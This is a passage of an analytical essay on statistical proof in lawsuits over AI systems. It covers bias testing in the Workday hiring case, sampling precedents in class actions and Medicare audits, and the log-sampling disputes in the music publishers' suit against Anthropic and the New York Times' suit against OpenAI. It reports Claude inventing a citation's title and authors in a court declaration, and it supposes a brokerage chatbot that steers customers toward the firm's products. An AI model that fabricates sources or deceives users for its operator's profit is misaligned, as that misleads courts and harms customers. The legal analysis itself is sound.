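The most useful comparison would be between the share of applicants over 40 who received a low score and the share of younger applicants for the same jobs who did. Scores are better evidence than hiring decisions, which also reflect the choices of human recruiters. The calculation requires each applicant's score, job and age, or a proxy for age such as graduation year. After the May 2026 order, the available sources are enough for only parts of this calculation.

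| Source | Can the plaintiffs get it? | What they could calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias tests | No | Nothing |
| Customers' applicant data | From customers, by subpoena | Score rates by group at customers that comply, if the data includes age or a proxy |
| Workday's own employment reports | Yes | Workforce shares by race and sex at one employer, and selection rates if the documents count applicants |
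| Plaintiffs' own accounts | Yes | Rejection rates among people who joined the case |

Customers that comply with subpoenas may not be typical of the more than 11,500 organizations that use Workday's software, so their results might not hold for the rest. The workforce reports are closer to the *Hazelwood* evidence. They could show a shortage of some group at Workday itself, but they do not include age, and a shortage could predate the company's use of the AI features.

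The plaintiffs' own rejections prove little without a comparison group. If each application has a 3% chance of success, 100 independent applications will all fail about 5% of the time. If the chance of success is 5%, that figure falls to 0.6%, and if it is 1%, the figure rises to 37%. How surprising Mobley's record is therefore depends on his strength as a candidate and the difficulty of the job market. People with long runs of rejections are also more likely to sue, so such a run is less surprising in a plaintiff than in a randomly chosen applicant.

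Workday said in a filing that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing these two groups of employers would be a good design with complete application records, because it could show what changes when the AI is on. But it is weak evidence when the accounts come from people who joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them. Nearly all their applications failed in both groups, so even a real difference would be hard to see. It would be better to compare how older and younger applicants fared at each kind of employer.

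Privilege protects Workday's analysis, but it does not prevent the plaintiffs from doing their own with data they obtain elsewhere. Even so, the order gives companies an incentive to test for bias through their lawyers, because they can then tell the public that they test while keeping the results from the people they may have harmed.

### Harms without a comparison group

Employment cases are a good model for complaints that a chatbot treats groups differently. If it gives worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect, the law supplies the hypothesis to test, which is that the rate of bad advice should be the same for them as for other users. The test therefore doesn't require anyone to decide how much bad advice is acceptable.

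Confounding, the main obstacle in the British hip case, can still make a raw disparity misleading. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of messages about a personal crisis and 0.1% of other messages, regardless of the sender's age. If 10% of teenagers' messages and 2% of adults' are about a crisis, the failure rates are 0.29% for teenagers and 0.14% for adults. Whether this twofold difference counts against the developer depends on the legal theory. It is weak evidence of unequal treatment, but a reasonable basis for arguing that a product popular with teenagers needs to handle crises better.

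Many of the worst outputs have no comparison group. No group of users should receive encouragement to commit suicide, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous drug doses produces no disparity. The benchmark then has to come from another source, such as a competing system or a safer design. The arithmetic from *Castaneda* still applies, with an acceptable failure rate in place of the population share.

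The result can then be as sensitive to the benchmark as it was in *Hazelwood*. Suppose a system answers 2,000 different, randomly chosen prompts, and 40 of the answers are harmful. If 1% is acceptable, the expected number of harmful answers is 20 and the excess is 4.5 standard deviations. If 1.5% is acceptable, the excess is only 1.8 standard deviations, and at 2% there is none. The *Hazelwood* Court at least had two census figures for the same occupation and a list of facts that would help a judge choose between them. For most kinds of harmful output, no comparable official figure exists, so the parties will have to produce evidence for the benchmark as well as the failure rate.

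## Samples as proof in class actions and reimbursement disputes

A court that knows a chatbot's failure rate and has a benchmark to compare it with may be able to find the chatbot defective. If thousands of users sue together, the court must also decide what the rate proves about each user. American judges have faced the same question in cases involving torture victims, asbestos workers, meatpackers and bankers, when lawyers asked them to examine a few claims and apply the result to the rest. Federal agencies routinely extrapolate from samples to recover money from doctors and hospitals.

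### The common question

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge certify a class only if its members share a question of law or fact, a requirement called commonality. If the class seeks damages, the shared questions must also predominate over the individual ones.

The leading decision on commonality is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). Six women claimed that Wal-Mart paid women less than men in comparable jobs and made them wait longer for promotion. A lower court had certified a class of about 1.5 million. Justice Scalia's majority opinion, quoted in Blackman's *Instant Analysis* (2011), required the class to share a question whose answer would settle an issue central to every claim "in one stroke". Wal-Mart left most pay and promotion decisions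 to local managers, so the women were suing over millions of separate decisions. Without "some glue" holding together the reasons for those decisions, a trial could not establish why each woman's manager had passed her over.

The women's statistician, Richard Drogin, found disparities between men and women region by region. The majority replied that a few stores might account for a regional gap, and that even a gap in every store would not show that the managers had a common reason for it. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting with three colleagues, thought letting managers decide without standards was itself a policy that all the women could challenge.

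### Average awards

In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), an appeals court approved a judgment for thousands of people based on a sample of 137 claims. A jury had already found the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, liable for torture, summary executions and disappearances. About 9,500 claims passed an initial check. On a statistician's advice, the trial court drew 137 at random, and a special master, an official appointed by the court, supervised depositions in the Philippines. He judged six of the claims invalid. For claims outside the sample, he recommended the sample's average award for the same type of abuse, with the total reduced to account for the share of claims likely to be invalid. The jury rejected only two of the 137 claims and otherwise largely accepted his figures, awarding more than $760 million in compensation.

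Six invalid claims in 137 is 4.4%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 9.3%, so the full set may have contained anywhere from 150 to 880 invalid claims. The estate had little interest in which claims were invalid, since the total already allowed for them. People with valid claims received slightly less, while some people with invalid claims received an average award. The Ninth Circuit called the method unorthodox but accepted it because trying nearly 10,000 claims one at a time was impractical.

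The sampling design in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (1998) was at least as careful, but the Fifth Circuit rejected it. A Texas trial judge had 2,298 asbestos cases, which would have taken four and a half years to try at ten a week. He divided them by disease, drew a random sample from each group, and had two juries set damages for the sampled plaintiffs. Every other plaintiff would receive the average award for their disease.

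| Disease | Cases | Sampled | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

The plan failed because no jury had found that Pittsburgh Corning, the main remaining defendant, had injured any particular person in the sample, not because of the sample's size. The judge had told the juries to assume that every plaintiff's exposure to asbestos was sufficient to cause the disease. The parties then agreed on a fixed share of responsibility for each manufacturer, while the defendants kept their objections to the whole plan. The Fifth Circuit had rejected an earlier plan, explaining that causation and damage under Texas law "focus upon individuals, not groups". It rejected this one too, after what the University of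 Texas School of Law's *Complex Litigation* (1998) describes as a decade of litigation.

The jury awarded nothing to 12 of the 160 sampled plaintiffs. At that rate, about 160 of the others would have lost at trial, yet the plan gave each of them at least half a million dollars before any division of responsibility. *Hilao* had the same flaw on a smaller scale, but there the jury had found the estate liable before anyone drew a sample.

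The Ninth Circuit later suggested using the *Hilao* method to calculate back pay for the women at Wal-Mart. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula". Under the second stage of *Teamsters*, Wal-Mart had a right to defend its treatment of each woman. SCOTUSblog's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* shows that the justices divided 5–4 on commonality, but the four dissenters joined the part of the opinion that rejected the *Hilao* method.

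### 744 timed observations

In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict based on averages. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Federal law requires overtime pay only beyond 40 hours a week, and Tyson had not recorded how long the workers took to change. The class had 3,344 members, according to Orrick's *Supreme Court Affirms Class Certification and Judgment Predicated upon Representative Evidence*. Their expert, Kenneth Mericle, analyzed 744 videotaped observations. Carlton Fields' *Sample This* gives his averages as 18 minutes a day in one department and 21.25 in another.

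A second expert added these averages to each worker's recorded hours. With 18 minutes added per day, a worker with 39 recorded hours in a five-day week would reach 40.5 hours, so Tyson would owe half an hour of overtime. A worker with 38 recorded hours would reach only 39.5 and have no claim.

The Court upheld the verdict by six votes to two. Tyson had wanted a general ban on such evidence in class actions, but Justice Kennedy thought a ban would "reach too far", the ABA Journal reported. Under his rule, a class may use a sample to prove a fact if each member could have used the same sample to prove it in an individual suit.

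LexBlog's *FLSA and Mt. Clemens after Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) explains that the workers had no individual time records with which to prove their total hours, which is why Mericle's study satisfied this rule. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that an employee in this position can prove the amount of work by "just and reasonable inference". The employer must then produce precise figures or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it can do neither, the court may award approximate damages. A Tyson worker suing alone could therefore have relied on the study.

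A woman suing Wal-Mart on her own could not have relied on Drogin's regional figures in the same way, because they revealed little about her own manager's reasons. OnLabor's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* points out that the Tyson workers already had the same plant, the same pay policy and similar work before anyone took a measurement. Their sample measured the extent of an injury to an existing group, while the Wal-Mart plaintiffs needed their statistics to show that a group with a common injury existed.

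The *Tyson* jury awarded about $2.9 million, less than half of what the plaintiffs' experts had calculated, which suggests that it thought Mericle's averages were too high. If the true figure was 10 minutes a day, the worker with 39 recorded hours had no claim. Nobody could tell from the verdict which workers had passed 40 hours, and Akin Gump's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) notes that the Court did not resolve how to keep uninjured members from sharing in the award.

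### Names from a hat

The Supreme Court of California's *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2014) describes in unusual detail how a sample can go wrong. A class of 260 loan officers claimed overtime pay from their bank. The bank replied that they were exempt as outside salespeople, which under California law means employees who spend more than half their working time selling away from the office. Both sides' statisticians had views on how to choose a sample, but the trial judge had a clerk draw 20 names "from the proverbial hat" and added the two named plaintiffs. Twenty-one people eventually testified, and the judge concluded from their evidence that the bank owed overtime to all 260, at an average of 11.86 hours a week. The judge awarded about $15 million.

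The 95% interval ran from 6.72 to 17.00 hours. The relative margin of error (half the width of the interval as a percentage of the estimate) was 43.3%, which even the plaintiffs eventually conceded was too high. Reducing the margin to 10% would have required testimony from roughly 160 of the 260 officers, assuming that the rest varied as much as the sample. Sampling saves little work when the class is small and its members differ a lot.

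The sample did not stay random either. After the draw, the judge gave everyone a second chance to leave the class. Four of the 20 people drawn did so, compared with five of the other 250, a disparity chance would produce only about 0.2% of the time. Two of the four said the plaintiffs' lawyers had urged them to leave. The judge removed another person from the sample because their duties were unusual. A sixth ignored a subpoena but would still have received an average award. The plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen the two named plaintiffs, after replacing four earlier ones who testified that they worked mostly outside the office. The bank had statements from more than 70 class members who said the same, but the judge would not hear evidence from anyone outside the sample.

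On liability, all 21 witnesses said they worked mostly indoors. By the exact version of the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 13% of the class working mostly outside. Richard Drogin, the plaintiffs' own statistician, accepted this figure. It means that up to about 34 people may have had no right to the money the judge awarded them.

The California Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Duran*. It held that experts must help design the sample and that the defendant must have a chance to attack it and present its defenses, but it did not decide whether a sample can ever prove an employer's liability to a whole class. In *Bell v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2004), by contrast, a court had already settled liability. The two sides' experts took 50 depositions as a pilot, used them to calculate the sample they needed, and ended with 295 depositions and a margin of error of less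 than an hour a week. After *Duran* went back to the trial court, a judge refused to certify a class, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2018.

| Case | Sample | What it was meant to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hilao* | 137 of about 9,500 claims | Valid share and amount of damages | Upheld |
| *Cimino* | 160 of 2,298 cases | Damages, with exposure assumed | Rejected |
| *Dukes* | Proposed, for a class of 1.5 million | Who was owed back pay, and how much | Rejected |
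| *Bell* | 295 employees | Overtime hours | Largely upheld |
| *Tyson* | 744 observations, class of 3,344 | Unrecorded working time | Upheld |
| *Duran* | 21 of 260 employees | Liability and overtime hours | Rejected |

Sample size does not explain these results, since the sample upheld in *Hilao* had fewer claims than the one in *Cimino* and came from a larger population. The samples that courts upheld measured an amount or a share of valid claims after other evidence had tied the defendant to the harm. The other lesson from *Duran* for an investigator who samples conversation logs is that people with a stake in the result must not be able to remove items once they know which ones were sampled.

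### Overpayments to doctors and hospitals

Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays too many claims to check each one. Its contractors may extrapolate from a sample once they have found a sustained or high level of payment error, or have tried and failed to teach the provider to bill correctly. They choose a period, draw a random sample of the provider's claims from it, and compare each sampled claim with the patient's medical record. They then estimate the debt by multiplying the average overpayment per sampled claim by the total number of claims in the period.

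The contractor usually demands less than the estimated overpayment. Under Medicare's manual, contractors should in most situations use the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, which falls below the true overpayment in about 90% of samples. Suppose a hospital submitted 10,000 claims, and a sample of 100 has an average overpayment of $50 with a standard error of $12. The estimated total overpayment is $500,000. The lower limit is $50 − 1.28 × $12, or about $34.60 a claim, so the contractor demands about $346,000.

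The law presumes that the extrapolated total is correct, and the provider has to rebut it. The provider can argue that particular sampled claims were proper, which reduces the total if it succeeds, or that the sampling was invalid. It can also produce records of claims outside the sample. The D.C. Circuit approved sampling in *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991), partly because providers had this opportunity to respond.

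Courts have been less consistent under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly submit false claims for public money. A defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, so the number of false claims matters. In *United States ex rel. Martin v. Life Care Centers of America* (2014), a Tennessee judge let the government extrapolate from 400 nursing-home admissions to more than 54,000. A year later, in *United States ex rel. Michaels v. Agape Senior Community*, a South Carolina judge refused to allow sampling, even though reviewing every claim would have cost at least $16 million. The judge reasoned that the patients' records still existed and that whether each patient had needed the treatment was a separate medical question. The Fourth Circuit agreed to hear an appeal but then declined to rule on whether sampling was allowed.

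For claimants against AI companies, a full set of logs is the best possible source for a random sample. But under the *Agape* ruling, the existence of full logs also weakens the legal argument for relying on a sample, because the court can insist on examining every relevant conversation.

### A penalty for each failure

If a statute imposed a fixed penalty for each harmful output, and a regulator estimated the number of such outputs from a sample of a chatbot's conversations, the Medicare rule would be an attractive starting point for setting the total penalty. It gives the benefit of sampling error to the party that has to pay, and a larger sample would generally let the regulator collect more. If the wide interval had been the only problem with the sample in *Duran*, the court could have dealt with it under the same rule by awarding overtime pay for about 8.5 hours a week instead of 11.86.

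The table applies the rule to a chatbot with a million conversations, using exact binomial limits and assuming that the sampled conversations are independent.

| Conversations sampled | Harmful | Estimated total | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 20,000 | 8,800 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 20,000 | 18,700 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 500 | 53 |

The discount is modest when the failure is common and the sample is reasonably large. For the rare failure in the last row it is about 90%, and if the sample contains no failures the company pays nothing. Rare failures include most of the most serious ones, so companies get the largest discounts where a legislature would probably want the rule to be strict. Stratified sampling would help, because a regulator could take most of its sample from conversations about suicide or overdoses. The company also has an incentive to keep samples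 small by making its logs slow or expensive to obtain. A sensible statute would withdraw the discount from a company that does this, and let any company replace the estimate with a full count at its own expense.

The lower limit accounts only for sampling error. It would not have corrected for the lawyers' influence over the *Duran* sample, and it does not correct for reviewers who mislabel harmless outputs as harmful. The number of failures also depends on how much people use the system. A company whose chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations will owe penalties for about 1,000 failures over ten million conversations, while a company whose chatbot fails once in 20 will owe penalties for about 500 over 10,000 conversations. Penalties per failure may be a suitable way to compensate people for harm, but they are a poor measure of how badly a company designed its product.

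A regulator also should not use the lower limit to decide whether a system is defective, because it favors the product in the same way as the confidence-interval rule in the British hip case. This bias is more serious than underestimating a debt, which costs the Treasury money, because leaving a dangerous chatbot in use may kill someone.

### One system, different conversations

Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers how AI changes the prospects of class actions in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (Washington University Law Review). Replacing many human decision-makers with one system tends to help claimants. If Wal-Mart had used a single algorithm for promotions, the women who sued could have tested the algorithm for bias, and the result would have been relevant to all of them. Tenants have made a similar argument against landlords who set rents with the same pricing software.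 The landlords answer that the software only made recommendations, which each was free to ignore.

AI can also make a deception claim harder to try for a whole class at once. A brokerage that replaces a standard web page with a chatbot will tell each customer something different, and because the chatbot is stochastic, it may steer two customers with the same finances and preferences toward different products. Wilf-Townsend cautions against overstating this effect, since conversations with human brokers differ too. The differences matter only if they are relevant to what the claimants have to prove.

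Claims about what a developer did before release are usually easier to combine than claims about individual outputs. For example, authors who object to the copying of their books for training mainly need to show that the books were in the training data, while those who object to outputs may have to compare each output with each book. Legislators can also make claims easier to combine by making the use of a certain tool unlawful whatever its result. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that an AI-scored video interview was a lie-detector test, which Massachusetts law forbids employers to require. On that theory, every applicant who took the interview has the same claim, regardless of how the AI scored them.

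Chang is more pessimistic in a note on copyright suits against AI developers, arguing that under the Supreme Court's current case law, courts cannot properly certify the vast majority of proposed classes seeking actual damages. The two positions are compatible, because a common act of copying may settle liability while each author still has a different loss to prove.

The later parts of the article discuss harm that is visible only in a group. In one hypothetical, a brokerage's chatbot recommends the firm's more profitable products to 5,000 customers, when an honest chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000. The excess of 1,000 can be proved, but it may be impossible to identify the individual victims. An honest chatbot would also have recommended the products to many of the 5,000, and either system could give a different answer if run again for the same customer. Comparison with a neutral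 system is not conclusive, because equally neutral systems may treat the same customer differently.

Wilf-Townsend suggests calculating the damages for 1,000 victims and dividing them among all 5,000 customers, so that each receives 20% of a full award. The company pays for the harm it caused and no more, but no victim gets full compensation and most of the recipients lost nothing. Courts have been reluctant to adopt this approach in toxic-substance cases, where it originated, so it would probably need legislation. Each customer's share also depends heavily on the benchmark. If experts can say only that an honest chatbot would have recommended the products to between 3,500 and 4,500 people, the share could range from 10% to 30%.

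Another hypothetical involves a class of little-known authors whose books a developer used without permission. Removing any one book would not have affected the model, but removing all of them would have made it commercially worthless. No single author can show that the developer profited from their book, even though the books together account for all of the profit. American law generally has no way for a class to win when none of its members has a valid claim, so this class too would need a new statute or an inventive court.

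### Applying *Tyson* to the users of one chatbot

The chatbot in the earlier example of stratified sampling gave harmful answers to 3.8% of questions about overdoses and 0.2% of other questions about medicines. Suppose 10,000 people each asked the same version of it one question about an overdose, in their own words, and want to sue as a class.

The class could probably use a random sample of the logs to prove that the version was defective. Every member used the same model, and any of them suing alone would offer the same failure rate as evidence about its design, so the class satisfies the *Tyson* rule even though the members' prompts differed. The class should not include people who asked about hay fever tablets, because they could not rely on the overdose rate in their own suits. They would need a separate group with its own sample, like the disease categories in *Cimino*. A class that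 spanned several versions would have the same problem unless the company had left the relevant behavior unchanged.

The sample cannot prove that a particular member received a harmful answer. About 380 of the 10,000 did, and a user who sued alone with only the 3.8% figure would lose. In *Tyson*, everyone in the class had spent some time changing, and 18 minutes roughly approximated how much. Here an average would not approximate anyone's experience, because each member either received a harmful answer or did not. Multiplying an average loss by 10,000 might give a fair total, as in *Hilao*, but most of the money would go to people the chatbot had not harmed.

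The logs can identify the 380, if the company has kept them. If it has not, claimants will invoke *Mt. Clemens*, but that decision rested on an employer's legal duty to keep time records, and it relaxed only the proof of how much unpaid work an employee had done. *Duran* refused to extend it to whether the employer owed anything at all. A court is more likely to draw inferences against the company from the missing logs, particularly if the company deleted them after learning of the dispute.

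Claimants may prefer to argue that everyone suffered the same injury. Paying subscribers could say that the company sold them a less safe product than it advertised, and the failure rate would then be direct evidence for each of them, whatever answers they received. This claim fits *Tyson* well, but each subscriber would recover little, and people who used the chatbot for free would recover nothing. A class could also ask only for an order to fix the defect, which avoids the individual awards that defeated the back-pay claims in *Dukes*.

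For people the chatbot seriously harmed, the most promising arrangement may be one that the Fifth Circuit did allow in the asbestos litigation. The court saw "no impediment" to a single trial on whether the products were defective and what the manufacturers had known. A court could similarly use a sample to decide whether the chatbot failed too often on overdose questions. Each of the 380 people would then have to prove what the answer had done to them, and the company could respond, for example, that a user had deliberately defeated its safeguards. Many users will never reach that stage, because consumer contracts often require private arbitration and forbid class actions, and American courts generally enforce such terms. A regulator that is not a party to the contract can still bring a case based on the failure rate alone.

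## Random samples of what a deployed system produced

A company's logs record the outputs its system gave real users, so a random sample of those logs can show how often a failure happened in ordinary use. Two American copyright suits show how claimants can get such a sample, how large it needs to be and what can go wrong with it.

### Five million records from Claude

In October 2023 Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, claiming that it had trained its chatbot Claude on the lyrics of about 500 songs and that Claude reproduced them for users. Anthropic held hundreds of millions of records from the six months starting September 22, 2023, each with one prompt and Claude's output. Both sides eventually agreed that Claude's typical uses could be relevant, but searching every record was technically impractical.

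In *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" instead. The sample had to include records from before and after the suit, with each output attached to its prompt. She barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months. For songs with distinctive titles, she also ordered a search for the word "lyrics" within 20 words of the title. A keyword search like this is good for finding examples, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of reproduction, because it misses reproductions in records that don't contain the keywords.

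Anthropic's data scientist pointed out that "statistically significant" normally describes the result of a test, not a sample. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, took the judge to want a representative sample, large enough to estimate how often users asked for lyrics. The usual formula for its size is

n = z²(1 − p)/(pE²),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, p is the expected prevalence (the share of records that are relevant) and E is the relative margin of error. For the purpose of the calculation, both sides accepted a prevalence of 0.00006, or 6 records in 100,000. They disagreed about the margin. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers asked for a margin of 5%, which they said required 24.5 million records, and Anthropic proposed 25%, which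 required about 1 million. (The formula gives 25.6 million for a 5% margin. A correction for the finite size of the dataset would account for the difference.)

The publishers argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as one of Anthropic's founders using Claude to look up the publishers' lyrics. This was a weak reason for a larger random sample. If the dataset held 500 million records, a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular record. Searching the founder's account would be a far more efficient way to find such an event.

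Anthropic replied that the publishers had alleged massive infringement but were now treating requests for lyrics as if they were as rare as lightning strikes. The two positions are compatible, because a prevalence of 0.006% in 500 million records means 30,000 requests.

At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted any margin from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted any from 10% to 50%. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format some of the citations in Chen's written declaration, and Claude had invented a title and authors for an article cited in support of the 25% margin. The link led to the real article, but the judge struck out the paragraph that cited it and said the error damaged the declaration's credibility.

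The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) settled on a margin of about 11.3%, within the range that both experts accepted. The formula then gives

1.96² × 0.99994/(0.00006 × 0.113²) ≈ 5.01 million,

and the judge ordered 5 million records. At the assumed prevalence, about 300 of them should be relevant.

That number depends only on the margin when p is very small, because 1 − p is then almost 1 and the formula reduces to np ≈ (z/E)². With a margin of 11.3%, (1.96/0.113)² is about 301. The sample has to be large enough to contain about 300 relevant records, and the rarer they are, the more irrelevant ones it will also contain.

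| Sample | Relative margin | Relevant records expected | 95% interval around an estimate of 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, 1 million | 25% | 60 | 0.0045% to 0.0075% |
| Court's order, 5 million | 11.3% | 300 | 0.0053% to 0.0067% |
| Publishers' proposal, 24.5 million | 5% | 1,470 | 0.0057% to 0.0063% |

The order guarantees a sample of 5 million records but not the precision of the estimate. If the true prevalence were a tenth of the assumed figure, the sample would contain about 30 relevant records, and the margin of error would be about 36%. The assumed prevalence was also for requests for lyrics, so if Claude refused most of those requests, the estimated rate of reproductions would be much less precise.

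### Equal samples from unequal periods

The judge ordered Anthropic to draw half of the sample at random from the 27 days up to October 18, 2023, when the publishers sued, and half from the following 156 days. The publishers had proposed taking records from fixed days around the filing. Chen objected that those days might have an unusual mix of weekdays and weekends, or that the suit might have affected activity. Random selection within each period removes most of this problem, but the equal split makes the sample as a whole unrepresentative of the six months.

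Suppose the first period contains 10% of all the records. (By length alone it would be 15%, but Claude probably had fewer users then.) A record from the first period was then nine times as likely to be sampled as one from the second. Suppose also that 200 of the 2.5 million sampled early records are relevant (0.008%), and 100 of the 2.5 million sampled later ones (0.004%). Pooling them gives 300 in 5 million, or 0.006%. The correct estimate for the six months weights each period's rate by its share of all the records, as in the earlier stratified sampling example about overdose questions, which gives 0.1 × 0.008% + 0.9 × 0.004% = 0.0044%. The pooled figure is too high by more than a third.

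Weighting also reduces precision somewhat. If both periods had the same rate, the margin for the whole six months would be about 14.5% instead of 11.3%, because only half of the sample comes from the larger period. But the equal split works well for comparing the periods. Anthropic added safeguards after the publishers sued. If the safeguards had cut the rate from 0.006% to 0.003%, the two samples would contain about 150 and 75 relevant records, a difference of five standard deviations.

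A before-and-after comparison is also difficult because the publishers' investigators were using Claude in the weeks before the suit. The publishers have disclosed about 4,659 prompts and outputs from their investigation. If the first period held 50 million records, a prevalence of 0.006% would amount to only 3,000 requests for lyrics, so a few thousand test prompts could double the apparent rate. Van Keulen's first order let Anthropic replace other users' names with codes but required it to identify the accounts of its own staff and any publishers' accounts it knew of, so an analyst can exclude the tests.

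The publishers asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in March 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) describes their evidence from Anthropic's records as a series of examples and gives no rate. In some examples, Claude reproduced lyrics when users had asked for a translation, help with homework or a new song. Counting requests for lyrics would miss many of these cases, so estimating harmful outputs requires labeling the outputs as well as the prompts. The litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed a hearing on the publishers' motion and Anthropic's opposing motion for October 21, 2026.

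### Twenty-four reproductions in 20 million conversations

The second case concerns news articles. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed, claiming among other things that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

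OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 1.2 per million conversations (0.00012%). OpenAI cites this rate in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) as proof that reproduction is extremely rare. The exact 95% interval for a count of 24 is about 15.4 to 35.7, so if the sample is sound, the rate is between 0.8 and 1.8 per million, a relative margin of about 40%. The 120 million conversations that the publishers wanted would have cut the margin to about 16%, and matching the 11.3% margin in the Anthropic case would have taken about 250 million.

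OpenAI is right that even the top of this interval is a very low rate. But the publishers say that the company has stored tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations. At 1.2 per million, every 10 billion conversations contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions (7,700 to 17,900 using the interval), and 50 billion contain about 60,000. Whether the rate or the count matters more depends on the legal question. OpenAI cites the rate to show that ChatGPT does not substitute for the publishers' articles, and the rate seems a reasonable measure of that because it shows how rarely users receive a verbatim reproduction. If each reproduction were instead a message encouraging suicide, few courts would be reassured by the low rate.

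The rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news. If 1% of conversations concerned news and all 24 reproductions occurred in those, the rate among them would be 120 per million. The publishers can fairly say that this is the relevant figure for a claim about how ChatGPT handles news, just as the failure rate on overdose questions is the relevant figure for a claim about how a system handles those questions.

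OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. These rates are weaker confirmation than they appear, because each presumably covers only that publisher's articles and is therefore part of a total, not another estimate of the same quantity. They also can't all come from the 20 million conversations, because 0.000002% of 20 million is less than half a conversation. The experts also had older logs, and the trade publication PPC Land reports that the two sides' opening reports identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations altogether.

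All these counts cover only exact or near-exact copying. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words long. A close paraphrase of a whole article would not count. The publishers complain about such paraphrases too, although OpenAI argues that a summary of facts does not infringe copyright.

### Deleted, replaced and redacted

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as they call themselves, make four main complaints about the sample:

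- *Deletion.* OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, including those that users had chosen to delete or not to save. It also compressed tens of billions of others, which made them unsearchable. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, and in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) she refused to reconsider. The publishers say that OpenAI went on deleting.
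- *Replacement.* Over a million conversations (5%) chosen for the sample had disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and the company substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, but these figures add up to slightly less than 9%.
- *Redaction.* OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived in late January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still concealed some of their names and web domains, which made their articles harder to find.
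- *Web retrieval.* ChatGPT can fetch pages from the web while it answers, and the publishers claim that it copies their current articles in this way. They say that the replacements left too few of these conversations in the sample. The older logs contain none.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court. OpenAI had repeatedly said that it could not readily search its logs for their articles. According to the motion, an OpenAI witness admitted in April 2026 that the company had tools for such searches and had assembled 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, by June 2023. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find as fact that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" reproduction, or would have contained it if OpenAI had produced them properly.

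OpenAI opposed the motion in August. *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026) quotes the company as calling the motion an "end run around proving their case" and defending the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI considers the disputed practices routine and the publishers' account wrong.

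The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion. The motion was still pending in September, when the publishers told the court that their claims about ChatGPT's outputs could not be decided until it was resolved. OpenAI's chronology of the case, with entries up to October 30, 2026, lists no decision. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, when she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproduction.

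### Why a larger sample would not help

The interval around OpenAI's rate accounts only for random sampling error. Its calculation relies on the assumption that every conversation had a known chance of being sampled, but deleted conversations could not be sampled.

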